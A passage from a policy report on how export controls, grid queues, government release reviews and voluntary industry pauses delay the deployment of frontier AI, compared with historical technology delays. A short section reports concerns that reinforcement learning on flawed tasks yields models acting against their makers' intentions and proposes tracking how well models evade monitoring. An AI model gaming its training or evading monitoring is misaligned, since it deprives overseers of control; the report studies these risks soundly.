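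Comparing countries by their largest sites exaggerates the gap if one country spreads its chips more thinly, but production figures also favour the United States. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Nvidia to produce roughly 25 times as much computing power as Huawei, and say export controls are why Huawei cannot catch up. Epoch AI's longer report finds that high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor, is Huawei's tightest limit until about 2028. The think tank CFR, which wants to keep the controls, says three million Nvidia H200s would have given China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029.

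The lag in models is much smaller. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts it at up to nine months. He blames export controls, immature domestic chips and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, so chip licensing can't account for the whole lag. Chinese companies still publish the best open-weight models, and they are learning to run them without Nvidia chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already serve popular models and have begun to train some. DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's newest chips handle substantial live traffic for one of its models.

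A nine-month lag in capability can hide a longer lag in use, because a company needs chips to train a model and then again each time the model answers a user's request. Suppose a chip can produce 1,000 words a second and an AI agent needs 50. One chip can then run 20 agents, and a company with 10,000 chips can run 200,000. If 400,000 customers want an agent at the same moment, the company must make half of them wait, raise its price or offer a smaller model. A more capable model would ease the shortage only if it also needed less computing for each answer.

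Chips used to serve customers are not available to train new models. Justin Lin, who then led development of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that meeting customer demand used up most of his team's computing power. *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (eWeek, 2026) reports that other Chinese AI leaders were also playing down talk of overtaking the United States that month. The H20 was attractive because it suits serving. Its processing score is only about 15 percent of the H100's, but its memory is slightly faster, and memory speed often limits how quickly a chip can produce text.

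The restrictions have probably caused little delay for ordinary chatbots in China, since many companies there offer them cheaply or for free. They mainly delay uses that need a lot of computing for each customer, such as agents that work for hours. Nobody has published an estimate of how many years that delay is.

### Building the licence into the chip

Once a chip has left the United States, BIS cannot easily tell where it is or how it is being used. Some researchers propose chips that enforce their own licences. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 mechanisms for monitoring or controlling AI hardware. In one design, thousands of small security blocks on the chip each hold an allowance of computation, which shrinks as the chip works. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops until the owner installs a new licence. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors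 each would take up about 0.5 percent of an H100's transistors.

An on-chip licensing system would therefore fit on the chip, but nobody has a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop one, and that getting it into enough of the world's chips would take another four years. If work began in January 2027, on-chip licences would become widely effective between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

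Regulators could use cruder tools now. Cloud companies record which chips each customer rents and for how long. Software can also recognise AI training from its power use and network traffic. It was 95 percent accurate in tests, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. These tools could help officials check whether a company has passed a legal threshold for training compute, but they don't work on unreported chips in a company's own building.

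On-chip licences could lengthen or shorten the wait for chips. If Congress required them before manufacturers had a design, exports would stop for years. If chips with these licences qualified for automatic export approval, the current wait could fall to almost nothing. In July 2026 Congress was considering a simpler measure, a Chip Security Act for tracking smuggled chips, which Forkast reports was in the Senate's annual defence bill. Another proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would give Congress 30 days to block individual licences, which would delay a sale by up to a month.

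### The queue for electricity

The largest new data centres use as much electricity as a city. Before a utility connects one, it must study whether its lines, substations and power plants can supply the site on the hottest day of the year, decide what equipment to build, negotiate who pays and then build it. Utilities often study requests in order, so each project waits for those ahead of it. New power plants wait in a separate queue, and those finished in recent years typically took about five years from request to operation.

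Waits vary widely by location. In northern Virginia, which has more data centres than anywhere else, the utility Dominion warned in 2024 that a connection of more than 100 megawatts could take up to seven years. In central Ohio, the utility AEP Ohio stopped signing agreements with new data centres in March 2023 and did not resume until July 2025. It then made customers commit to paying for most of the power they reserved, whether or not they used it, and requests fell from 30 gigawatts to 13. Many of the earlier requests had apparently been speculative, like the applications that swamped the FCC when it gave out cellular licences by lottery. Utility Dive's article collection *Data Centers and the US Grid* includes a warning from NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, that connection delays make demand harder to forecast.

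Only part of a data centre's wait for power is institutional delay. Epoch AI's satellite record, *Huawei Horinger* (2026), shows the first building running in June 2025, 20 months after work on the land started in October 2023. If an American building also took 20 months, the utility's study took 24, and a new substation took another 30 after the study, the finished building would wait 34 months for power. Without the study, it would still wait 10 months for the substation, so the study accounts for 24 months of the delay and the equipment for 10.

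The federal government has tried to shorten the studies. In October 2025 the energy secretary asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates electricity transmission between states, to consider taking charge of connections for large users, and to act by the end of April 2026. FERC acted on 18 June. It ordered six regional grid operators to reform their connection rules or justify them, according to Industrial Info Resources' *FERC to RTOs*, but did not write a national rule. *FERC fast-tracks data centre grid connections* (Stan, 2026) described the result as a fast lane. *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision* (Howland, 2026) reports one commissioner's warning that FERC would dictate solutions if the operators failed to find their own.

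The largest grid operator, PJM, serves 13 states, including Virginia and Ohio. It planned to cut power during shortages to large users that had not brought matching new power plants. In October FERC rejected most of the plan, finding that it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). The operators filed new proposals on 16 November. PJM's would study power plants and large users together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

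FERC still has to rule on those proposals. Allsup (2026) found in *Data centers aren’t getting the federal fast lane they hoped for* that developers faced rules "more fractured than ever" at the end of November, thirteen months after the energy secretary's request. If PJM's process opens in mid-2027, the first data centres will finish review in mid-2028, and some will then have to wait for equipment.

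### Ways around the queue

Some developers generate their own power on site, which the industry calls "behind the meter" because the electricity never passes through the utility's meter. Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, opened its first Colossus data centre in Memphis in 2024 after about four months of work. It ran much of the site on portable gas turbines because the grid could supply only a fraction of the power it needed. Meta arranged for a pipeline company to build 400 megawatts of gas plants for its Prometheus campus in central Ohio.

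On-site power does not always solve the problem. Turbines pollute the neighbourhood and need air permits, and the largest ones have a backlog of several years, so a developer may end up waiting for turbines instead of a grid connection. One article in the Utility Dive collection that favours on-site power is by Bloom Energy, which sells the equipment.

A developer can also promise to use less power when the grid is short of it. Utilities build for the few hours a year when demand peaks, and have spare capacity most of the time. A data centre that switches to batteries or pauses its work in those peak hours may not need new lines. In an opinion article, *What data center developers need to know about FERC’s large load directives*, the electrical engineer Savalia (2026) expects such customers to get power faster under FERC's orders. FERC has already let SPP, which runs the grid across much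 of the Great Plains, sell large users a service that it can interrupt. A company can pause a training run for an afternoon with little harm, but customers expect its AI service to work during peak hours too. Interruptible power therefore does more to speed up training than deployment.

### Refused in one place, built in another

Local governments can block a data centre even where power is available. In August 2025 St. Charles, Missouri, banned new data centres for a year, and other American cities and counties have passed similar bans. The same month, Tucson's city council refused to annex the site of a large project outside the city limits. The developer kept the site, and state regulators approved the project's electricity contract four months later.

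Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and resumed in 2022. Developers built in Johor, just across the Malaysian border, and served many of the same customers from there. A forecast of how much AI people in Southeast Asia could use should therefore have assumed a delay of roughly the time it took companies to find land and power in Johor, which was much shorter than Singapore's pause of about three years.

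As long as Nvidia can sell every chip its suppliers make, a chip that the US government keeps out of China goes to another buyer, and the world's total AI computing power stays about the same. The H20 was a partial exception because Nvidia had designed it for China. The company sold about $650 million worth of H20s to a customer outside China but wrote off billions of dollars on the rest.

Chinese companies also rent computers in countries where the chips are available, so a model for users in Shanghai can be trained in Malaysia. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, puts their foreign cloud capacity at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026, about twelve times Horinger's, and expects 2.8 million by the end of 2027. This probably helps explain why Chinese models are only months behind even though Chinese data centres are so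 much smaller.

That forecast is from October, and in November the US government moved to close the route. BIS (2026) says its new rule will stop companies getting round the limits through data centres in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster, a data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence for advanced American chips if it provides more than 12 million points of processing performance to companies based in China. That is equivalent to only about 760 H100s. Data centres that already exceed the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. Chips going to Malaysia and four other countries now need licences too, with an exception for American companies. If BIS refuses most of these applications, Chinese developers will have few places left to move to, and the restrictions will start to delay their work instead of mostly relocating it.

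## Government control over the release of AI models

The Commerce Department can apply export law to AI models as well as to chips. On 12 June 2026 it used that law to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, three days after their launch. Anthropic brought them back on 1 July. The government has since drawn up what it describes as a voluntary system for examining new models before their release.

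### June 2026, day by day

President Trump signed an order on advanced AI on 2 June. *What the new AI cybersecurity order signals for content licensing* (Duque, 2026) describes its two main parts. Federal agencies must strengthen their own cybersecurity, and developers of the most capable models can choose to show them to the government up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days. The White House postponed a signing ceremony in May while officials disagreed about how far the order should go.

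| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs the order |
| 9 June | Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department tells Anthropic to stop foreign use of both models, and Anthropic withdraws them |
| 26 June | OpenAI confirms that GPT-5.6 will go first to a limited group |
| 1 July | Anthropic's two models return |
| Early August | The administration finishes its testing framework but does not publish it |

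The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, described Fable 5 as the version of Mythos 5 that the public could use and called the ban on foreign users "chaotic". An online service can't easily check every user's nationality, which is probably why the ban led to a withdrawal.

The withdrawal lasted 19 days, much shorter than the years-long delay to cellular telephones. But models go out of date much faster, and Anthropic was already selling a successor, Fable 5.2, by November. Customers who had built something on Fable 5 in its first three days also lost a working service, which is worse than getting it late.

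According to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 under pressure from the administration, and the government vetted the customers who got it. The public's wait is hard to measure because a company can widen a limited release in steps. The wait had lasted four days when Stratfor described it on 30 June, and it stopped mattering by the autumn at the latest, when the public was using GPT-6. The delay was therefore between four days and about three months.

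If the 30-day review overlaps with the developer's own testing, it delays release only when officials finish after the developer does or ask for changes.

### Voluntary, or a licence in practice?

The government says developers take part by choice. The order rules out "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". American Courant quotes this passage in an opinion piece and argues that the promise cannot hold.

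Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, published by the legal site Lawfare, calls the result a licensing system in practice. Under such a system, companies have to ask the government before they sell, and it can stop those that don't. The events of June support this description. The order invited companies to ask, and ten days later the Commerce Department showed that it could stop a sale under a different law. Two weeks after that, OpenAI accepted limits that the order did not require.

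Export law was convenient because Congress had already given the department power over exports. A formal licence for AI models would probably need a new act of Congress, since American courts now expect Congress to explicitly authorise rules of great economic importance.

The government has a reasonable case. Both Anthropic models came back within three weeks, and some customers could use GPT-5.6 from the start. But outsiders can't check how the system treats anyone else. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that the administration finished the framework in early August and kept it private. Conner works for the same think tank, so the two articles are better read as one opinion. His open questions include which models the framework covers and whether companies may still share models with foreign governments.

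A published licensing system would be easier to forecast. A chip exporter can calculate the chip's score and look up the nominal 90-day limit on the decision, but a company with a new model has no public test or deadline to plan around. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, argues that the order relies on broad executive discretion and sidesteps ordinary rulemaking, which also makes it harder to challenge in court. Hendrix (2026), in *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, concludes from the withdrawal that everyone involved needs a more stable system. According to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), some people in the industry had begun to miss the Biden administration's approach.

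Stratfor warns that such limits could let Chinese companies take the lead. A single 19-day delay won't do that if Chinese models are up to nine months behind, but repeated delays of unpredictable length could, especially with foreign customers, who would lose access first.

### What European experts expected

In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) asked a panel of European specialists in AI policy whether safety concerns would lead to severe restrictions on larger and more capable models within the next few years. Of the 22 who took part in that round, ten thought it unlikely or very unlikely, nine were neutral and two thought it likely. The panel answered in mid-2024, about eighteen months before the paper came out in December 2025.

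Taken literally, the panel's scepticism has held up so far. Developers released several stronger models after June 2026, and Chinese companies kept publishing open-weight models. But a reader of the survey would hardly have expected a government to take two leading models off the market within two years. The panel's comments suggest they had legislation in mind, mainly the EU's, but an American department imposed the restriction under an existing law.

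The question was also hard to score because it combined development with deployment, gave no date, and did not define "severely". A narrower question would have been more useful, such as whether any government would take a released model off sale for more than a week before the end of 2026. The panel had a precedent in Italy, where the privacy regulator had kept ChatGPT out of the country for about four weeks in 2023.

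The same panel did better on a broader question. About four in five thought it likely or very likely that, over the next ten years, AI would develop too fast for governments to keep up.

### What a compute threshold would catch

Any law on advanced models has to define which models it covers. One common method is a compute threshold, which covers models trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations. President Biden's 2023 order, which Trump revoked in January 2025, required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk.

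The total is easy to estimate:

operations = number of chips × peak operations per second × share of peak speed achieved × seconds

A developer running 25,000 Nvidia H100s at 40 percent of their peak speed of 990 trillion operations a second performs about 10¹⁹ operations a second. At that rate, training takes about 12 days to reach 10²⁵ operations and about 116 days to reach 10²⁶. A regulator who knows the number of chips and the planned schedule can therefore tell before training starts whether a model will cross a compute threshold set at either level, which tests of the finished model cannot show in advance.

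Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, wrote on 4 December 2026 that most Claude models released that year used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that these included models that set new performance records. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations would miss all of them. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology publication 机器之心, quotes co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that many used far fewer.

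The cause is better algorithms. Suppose that each year developers need only a third as much computation to reach the same capability. A model that took 10²⁶ operations in 2023 would then take about 4 × 10²⁴ in 2026, which is below the EU's threshold as well. Legislators could keep lowering the threshold, but each reduction would also cover more ordinary models, and laws change much more slowly than training methods.

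Another option is to regulate by developer. The first version of the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, based duties on the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Better algorithms don't make a company smaller, so a size threshold would last longer, though it could miss a small company with an unusually efficient model.

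### Three bills in Congress

As of 4 December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals for regulating the most advanced models, and none was law. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones. The table draws on the comparison by Hashim and colleagues.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
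|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Rep. Trahan | Sen. Schiff | Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy |
| Republican sponsor | None | None | Maloy |
| Who evaluates models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government staff inside the companies |
| Before release | Evaluation, with no binding federal safety standard | Government approval | Tests against federal safety standards |
| Limits on how fast capabilities grow | No | No | Yes, if the regulator requires them |

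The MONITOR Act would create the clearest licence, and Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect turn the administration's current practice into law. The SAFE AI Act is broader because, besides its liability clause, it would let the regulator require meaningful human oversight of AI development, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research.

Under the SAFE AI Act, the commerce secretary's power to issue emergency orders halting a model would start almost immediately, but most other measures would wait 18 months. During that time, the secretary could stop a release without the regular tests that would show whether stopping it was justified. The Commerce Department was in roughly the same position in June.

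None of the bills is likely to pass soon. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors must then reintroduce any unfinished bill. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September. Democrats will control Congress from January, but the president can veto what they pass. A legal requirement for federal testing before release therefore looks less likely than not before 2029.

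The bills could also subject a model's release to more than one delay. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, whose lead sponsor was Republican Jay Obernolte, would have set uniform national rules. He has not signed on to the revised bill, which leaves stronger state laws in place, as do the other two bills. A developer might then need to meet federal and California requirements separately, and the release would have to wait for whichever took longer.

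### Companies that hold back by choice

Anthropic's caution delayed public access for longer than the government did in June. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations, so that they could fix their software before others used such a model to attack it. The public got a model of the same class on 9 June, about two months later. The risk was real, because the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

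Later models may wait longer for release. Axios reported in November (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*) that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

A company that holds back a model alone loses customers to those that don't, so the companies have looked for ways to move together. On 29 September six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump. It had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed to form internal monitoring teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. They face no penalty for being late (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Reviews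 by company boards and standards for controlling models are due in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). None of these steps requires a company to delay a model.

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a stronger proposal, under which each company would adopt common limits and not cross them until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. One measure would be pretraining loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training.

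Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own figures, but he saw three problems with relying on loss:

- **It misses later training.** In the second stage, reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 against 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.
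- **Companies could cheat.** A developer could change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable.
- **It could push companies toward riskier methods.** They would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their makers' intentions. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Anthropic has evidence that flawed practice tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

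He would also track the finished model's abilities, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

Antitrust law makes any such arrangement risky because competitors generally cannot legally agree to sell less, though a company may decide to do so by itself. Pachocki's proposal has companies adopt the limits individually, which probably reduces the risk, but a court could still infer an agreement if they announce the same limit after discussing it.

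*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that chatbot subscribers filed the suit on 18 September, citing the companies' public support for slowing down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said safety work didn't have to wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, found in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators. Encouragement from officials is not an antitrust exemption, so the White House's involvement in the accord doesn't settle whether it is legal.

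Unlike the other institutions discussed here, antitrust law tends to bring public release forward, because it makes a joint slowdown harder to arrange.

### Models that stay inside the company

Release rules govern who outside the company can use a model. As soon as the model works, the developer's staff can still use it to write code, run experiments and help train the next model. Keeping a model private may even free chips that would otherwise serve customers.

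Anthropic's loss chart includes three internal models, dated August, September and November 2026, that the company had not released by 4 December. 机器之心 notes that the November model scores well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model. Some of the three may be experiments that Anthropic never meant to sell, so the chart doesn't show that the company held them all back for safety.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes AI systems doing a growing share of the work of building their successors. The evaluation group METR had unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR attributed about 80 percent of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI.

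Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI. He uses a model in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45, where labour includes work done by AI. If AI doubles labour alone, progress speeds up by about 46 percent. If the company also doubles the computing power for experiments, progress doubles. He argues that Anthropic had good reason to add computing power as AI made its researchers more productive, so not all of the gain should be credited to AI. Even by his lower estimate, AI has a substantial effect on research, and that effect doesn't depend on a public release.

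A government that blocks a release could widen the gap between what a developer can do and what everyone else can do. The SAFE AI Act addresses this by requiring tests before a company uses a model internally, as well as before it sells one.

A frontier model has two deployment dates, one for its developer and one for the public. By 4 December, Anthropic's August model had existed for at least 95 days and still had no public release date.

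## What the cases have in common and whether they carry over to AI

The delays range from none, for robotaxis in Phoenix, to more than a decade, for AM stereo. In the table, "Expected" is the date a company or official gave, or the date of first sale if nobody gave one.

| Case | Expected | Happened | Institutional delay | Mechanism | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cellular telephones | End of 1976 | October 1983 | 4 to 7 years | Spectrum and licences | FCC order, 1982 |
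| US voice mail | Early 1980s | 1990 | 5 to 7 years | Refused permission | End of the court's bar, 1988 |
| AM stereo | 1983 | Standard in 1993, few stations | 13 years to a standard | FCC indecision, standards war | Act of Congress, 1992 |
| 56K modems | Early 1997 | 1998 | 18 months at most | Standards war | ITU compromise |
| AI agent protocols | April 2025 | August 2025 | Very little | Rival protocols | Merger |
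| Radio links between cars | 2023 | Not yet | About 9 years so far | Coordination failure, spectrum, rival standards | Nothing yet |
| Robotaxis, Phoenix | End of 2021 | May 2023 | None | Engineering | Better cars |
| Robotaxis, New York | End of 2021 | Not yet | About 1 year (0 to 2.5) | State law | Nothing yet |
| New medical implants | No forecast | Slump from 1990 | 12 to 13 years of fewer inventions | Suppliers' fear of lawsuits | Act of Congress, 1998 |
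| US chip cards | October 2015 | Three-quarters of shops by 2019 | Up to 20 years behind other countries | Coordination failure | Card networks' liability rule |
| EU AI Act standards | April 2025 | First one in October 2026 | None for most products | Late standards | EU postponed the duties |
| Consumer AI products in the EU | Launch elsewhere | 3 to 11 months later | Up to 11 months | Privacy and competition law | Companies launched |
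| H200 chips in China | 2024 | Mid-2026 | About 2 years | Export licences | Case-by-case approval |
| Data-centre power, northern Virginia | On request | Up to 7 years later | Part of the wait | Grid queue | Nothing yet |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | Back on 1 July 2026 | 19 days | Export law | Return to the market |
| GPT-5.6 | June 2026 | By autumn 2026 | 4 days to 3 months | Government pressure | Wider release |

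Eight of the sixteen delays lasted about two years or more, if the wait for power in Virginia counts as one of them. The next table sorts the cases by five features that might explain why some delays lasted longer than others.

| Feature | Among the eight long delays | Among the eight short or zero delays |
|---|---|---|
| Needed permission before launch | Cellular, voice mail, implants, H200, data-centre power | Robotaxis in both cities, GPT-5.6 in practice |
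| Needed a scarce resource | Cellular, car radios, implants, H200, data-centre power | None |
| Did nothing for a lone user | AM stereo, car radios, chip cards | AI agent protocols |
| Left users no good way round | Cellular, implants | Robotaxis in New York |
| Outsiders gained from delay | Cellular, voice mail, car radios, H200 | Robotaxis in New York, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 |

Seven of the eight long delays involved a scarce resource or a product that was useless to a single user, compared with one of the eight short delays. Scarcity causes delay because an official who gives the resource to one party usually has to take it from another, who can object. The FCC took cellular spectrum from television stations, and a company that wants to sell H200 chips to China has to show that American customers won't face shortages. A product that is useless to a single user may meet no objections,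 but nobody has a reason to adopt it first.

AI agent protocols are the exception among the short delays because a protocol is useless if no other company supports it. But a developer can add one in software with little work, so going first takes little investment. Voice mail had a long delay even though a single subscriber could use it and it needed no spectrum, because the FCC and then a court refused to let the telephone companies sell it. A refusal alone can therefore delay a product for years, even if the product needs no scarce resource and is useful to a single customer.

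Whether a technology needs permission is often a poor guide to how long it will be delayed. Arizona gave Waymo permission years before its cars were ready, and California's utilities commission took about eight months to let it charge fares. The FCC took fourteen years to decide on cellular telephones, largely because it was also deciding who would get the spectrum and what they could do with it. Deciding only whether one product is acceptable is easier.

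During most of the long delays, users had an alternative, such as an answering machine, an FM radio or a card with a magnetic stripe. An alternative limits the harm, but it can prolong the delay, because people who can manage without the new product don't press for it. It shortens the wait only when it provides nearly the same thing as the new product. Chinese developers who rent chips in Malaysia get the computing power that export controls deny them at home, so AI in China is less far behind than the wait for the H200 suggests.

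Outsiders gained from both long and short delays, so the length of a delay probably depends more on their power over the decision than on what they gain. The radio carriers that feared cellular service could argue at the FCC and then in court. New York's governor withdrew her robotaxi plan after unions objected. Rival AI developers may have won customers while Claude Fable 5 was off the market, but they had no say in when it returned.

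Sixteen cases are too few to measure the effect of each feature, especially since several features occur together. Some of the sorting is also debatable. For example, the New York delay counts as short only because Waymo's cars became good enough recently, and the delay is growing every month.

### Choosing cases because they were late

Most of the older technologies are in the table because they were late, which makes institutional delay look longer and more common than it is. Suppose 100 products each need a regulator's approval, and the process delays ten of them by five years and the other 90 not at all. The average delay is six months, but a historian who looks for regulatory delays will find only the ten, whose average is five years. The historian will also notice that all ten needed approval, but so did the 90 that were not delayed.

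Simcoe's study of internet standards avoids much of this problem because it covers a decade of one organisation's documents, late or not. The delay in that study was about eight months, compared with eleven years for the contest over AM stereo, which historians remember because it went so badly.

Studying late products also leaves out those that never appeared. There were probably many services that Indiana's telephone company never proposed under its old rules, and inventors permanently abandoned some medical implants in the 1990s. A list of launch dates includes neither group, so it understates the harm that institutions can do.

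Comparisons between places are more reliable evidence of cause. Japan had cellular telephones almost four years before the United States, and Europeans got Apple Intelligence on their Macs months before they got it on their iPhones. In both cases the technology was much the same but the rules differed. These comparisons can't show how often rules cause delays, though, because researchers choose pairs in which something interesting happened.

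### Wi-Fi and chatbots

Wi-Fi grew out of a 1985 FCC rule that let companies sell low-power radios for three frequency bands, which anyone could use without a licence. The radios had to spread each signal over a wide range of frequencies so that many of them could share a band with microwave ovens and industrial heaters. Manufacturers still had to show that each model met the technical limits, but nobody had to win a hearing or an auction, or take frequencies from anyone else.

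Wi-Fi took fourteen years to reach a mass market after regulators permitted it. During that time, engineers made the radios faster and cheaper, and companies agreed on a common standard. An engineering committee started work on the standard in 1990 and finished the first version in 1997. A faster version followed in 1999, the year Apple began selling laptops that could use it. Licensing rules caused none of the delay, though the committee may have caused some of it.

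The radios for cars are a good comparison because they used a close relative of Wi-Fi. In 1999 the FCC reserved 75 MHz for them, while Wi-Fi had to share its band with kitchen appliances. Wi-Fi succeeded despite its worse spectrum because its first users didn't need anyone else to join them. A family that bought one Wi-Fi base station and one laptop card had a working wireless connection that evening, while a driver with the only radio on the road got no benefit from it.

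Chatbots spread further without prior permission. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, less than four years after it launched ChatGPT. Regulators intervened in some places, but only after the launch. Italy, for example, kept ChatGPT out for about four weeks in 2023.

These two products are a biased sample too, because they are famous for succeeding. The Humane AI Pin, a wearable assistant that went on sale in 2024, didn't need a regulator's approval of its AI either, and its maker stopped selling it within a year. A product that needs no permission can still fail because few people want it. The late cases and the successes give a rough range of possible delays, but not an average.

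### The argument that institutions will slow AI

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect AI to spread slowly even if its abilities keep improving fast. Their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, describes four stages in which researchers develop a capability, companies build products with it, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit, and many of these limits lie outside the AI system, so improving the system doesn't remove them. Their example is air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks are well known.

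They also distrust the usual evidence that AI is spreading fast, because having access to a product is different from using it. Almost a year after OpenAI put models that reason at length into ChatGPT, fewer than 1 percent of its users used one on any given day. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan cites estimates that 40 percent of American adults use generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Assuming that people get about 25 percent more done in the hours when they use AI, he estimates that this raises labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points.

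Narayanan and Kapoor are especially critical of a popular chart that shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months, faster than other famous services. Facebook and Instagram were of little use until people's friends had joined, Spotify began by invitation only, and Netflix launched with a small catalogue, whereas ChatGPT was useful to its first user. ChatGPT then took about a year to grow from 100 million users to 200 million, which they read as a sign that it had run out of curious early adopters.

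That slowdown didn't last. OpenAI has 1.2 billion users, six times as many. Their point about depth is harder to answer with a user count, which counts a person who asks one question a week the same as a programmer who works with AI all day. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that they understate AI's impact even though they compare it to electricity.

The older cases support part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. The AM stereo standards war continued even after engineers built a chip that could decode both surviving systems, and opposition to Waymo's cars in New York grew even as the cars improved. In both cases the obstacle lay outside the technology, as they would expect.

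But much of the delay they describe would occur even without any rule, permit or standard. Their main historical example is the electrification of factories. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, productivity across American manufacturing did not rise until two to four decades after factories began to adopt electric power. The delay arose because factory owners had to work out how to reorganise production around electric motors, not because regulators held the motors back. The cases in the table can't show whether AI will need a similar reorganisation, because nearly all of them cover the period before people could use a product.

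### Does software escape the old delays?

People who expect AI to spread fast point out that a developer can deliver a new model to every customer at once, with no factory to build and no equipment to install. Bengio and colleagues found, for example, that coding assistants came into widespread use among software developers within one to four years of release. A programmer needs no government licence to use one and benefits even if no colleague uses one.

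Most of the short delays in the table also involved software, whereas the AM stereo, car radio and chip card cases all required people to buy new equipment. Online delivery therefore removes one common cause of delay, the time it takes to replace radios, cars and shop terminals.

Online delivery doesn't remove the need for permission. Voice mail would have run on a central computer and reached customers over their existing telephone lines, which makes it the closest of the older cases to an online AI service, but it still waited five to seven years for permission. Online delivery also makes a product easier to withdraw. Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 from all its customers when the government objected, which nobody could have done with chip readers installed in shops.

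Some AI products, such as robots, will always involve more than software. In *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, Liu (2026) lists what a company has to do before a robot can work on its site, including safety certification, fitting the robot into the building, maintenance and redesigning the work. Once the robots are in place, though, one software update could improve them all at once. Liu therefore worries mainly that robots will eventually spread faster than governments can respond.

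Older rules can also rest on assumptions that may not hold for AI. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research institute that argues for lighter regulation, notes that in the United States, aviation rules require a certified pilot, car safety standards are written for cars with a driver, and the approval process for medical devices is designed for products that don't change after they are sold. The institute overstates the effect in claiming that such rules prevent the approval of autonomous systems, since Waymo runs thousands of driverless cars. But Zoox did have to wait for an exemption before it could charge for rides in a car without a steering wheel.

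### Would competition between countries hurry regulators?

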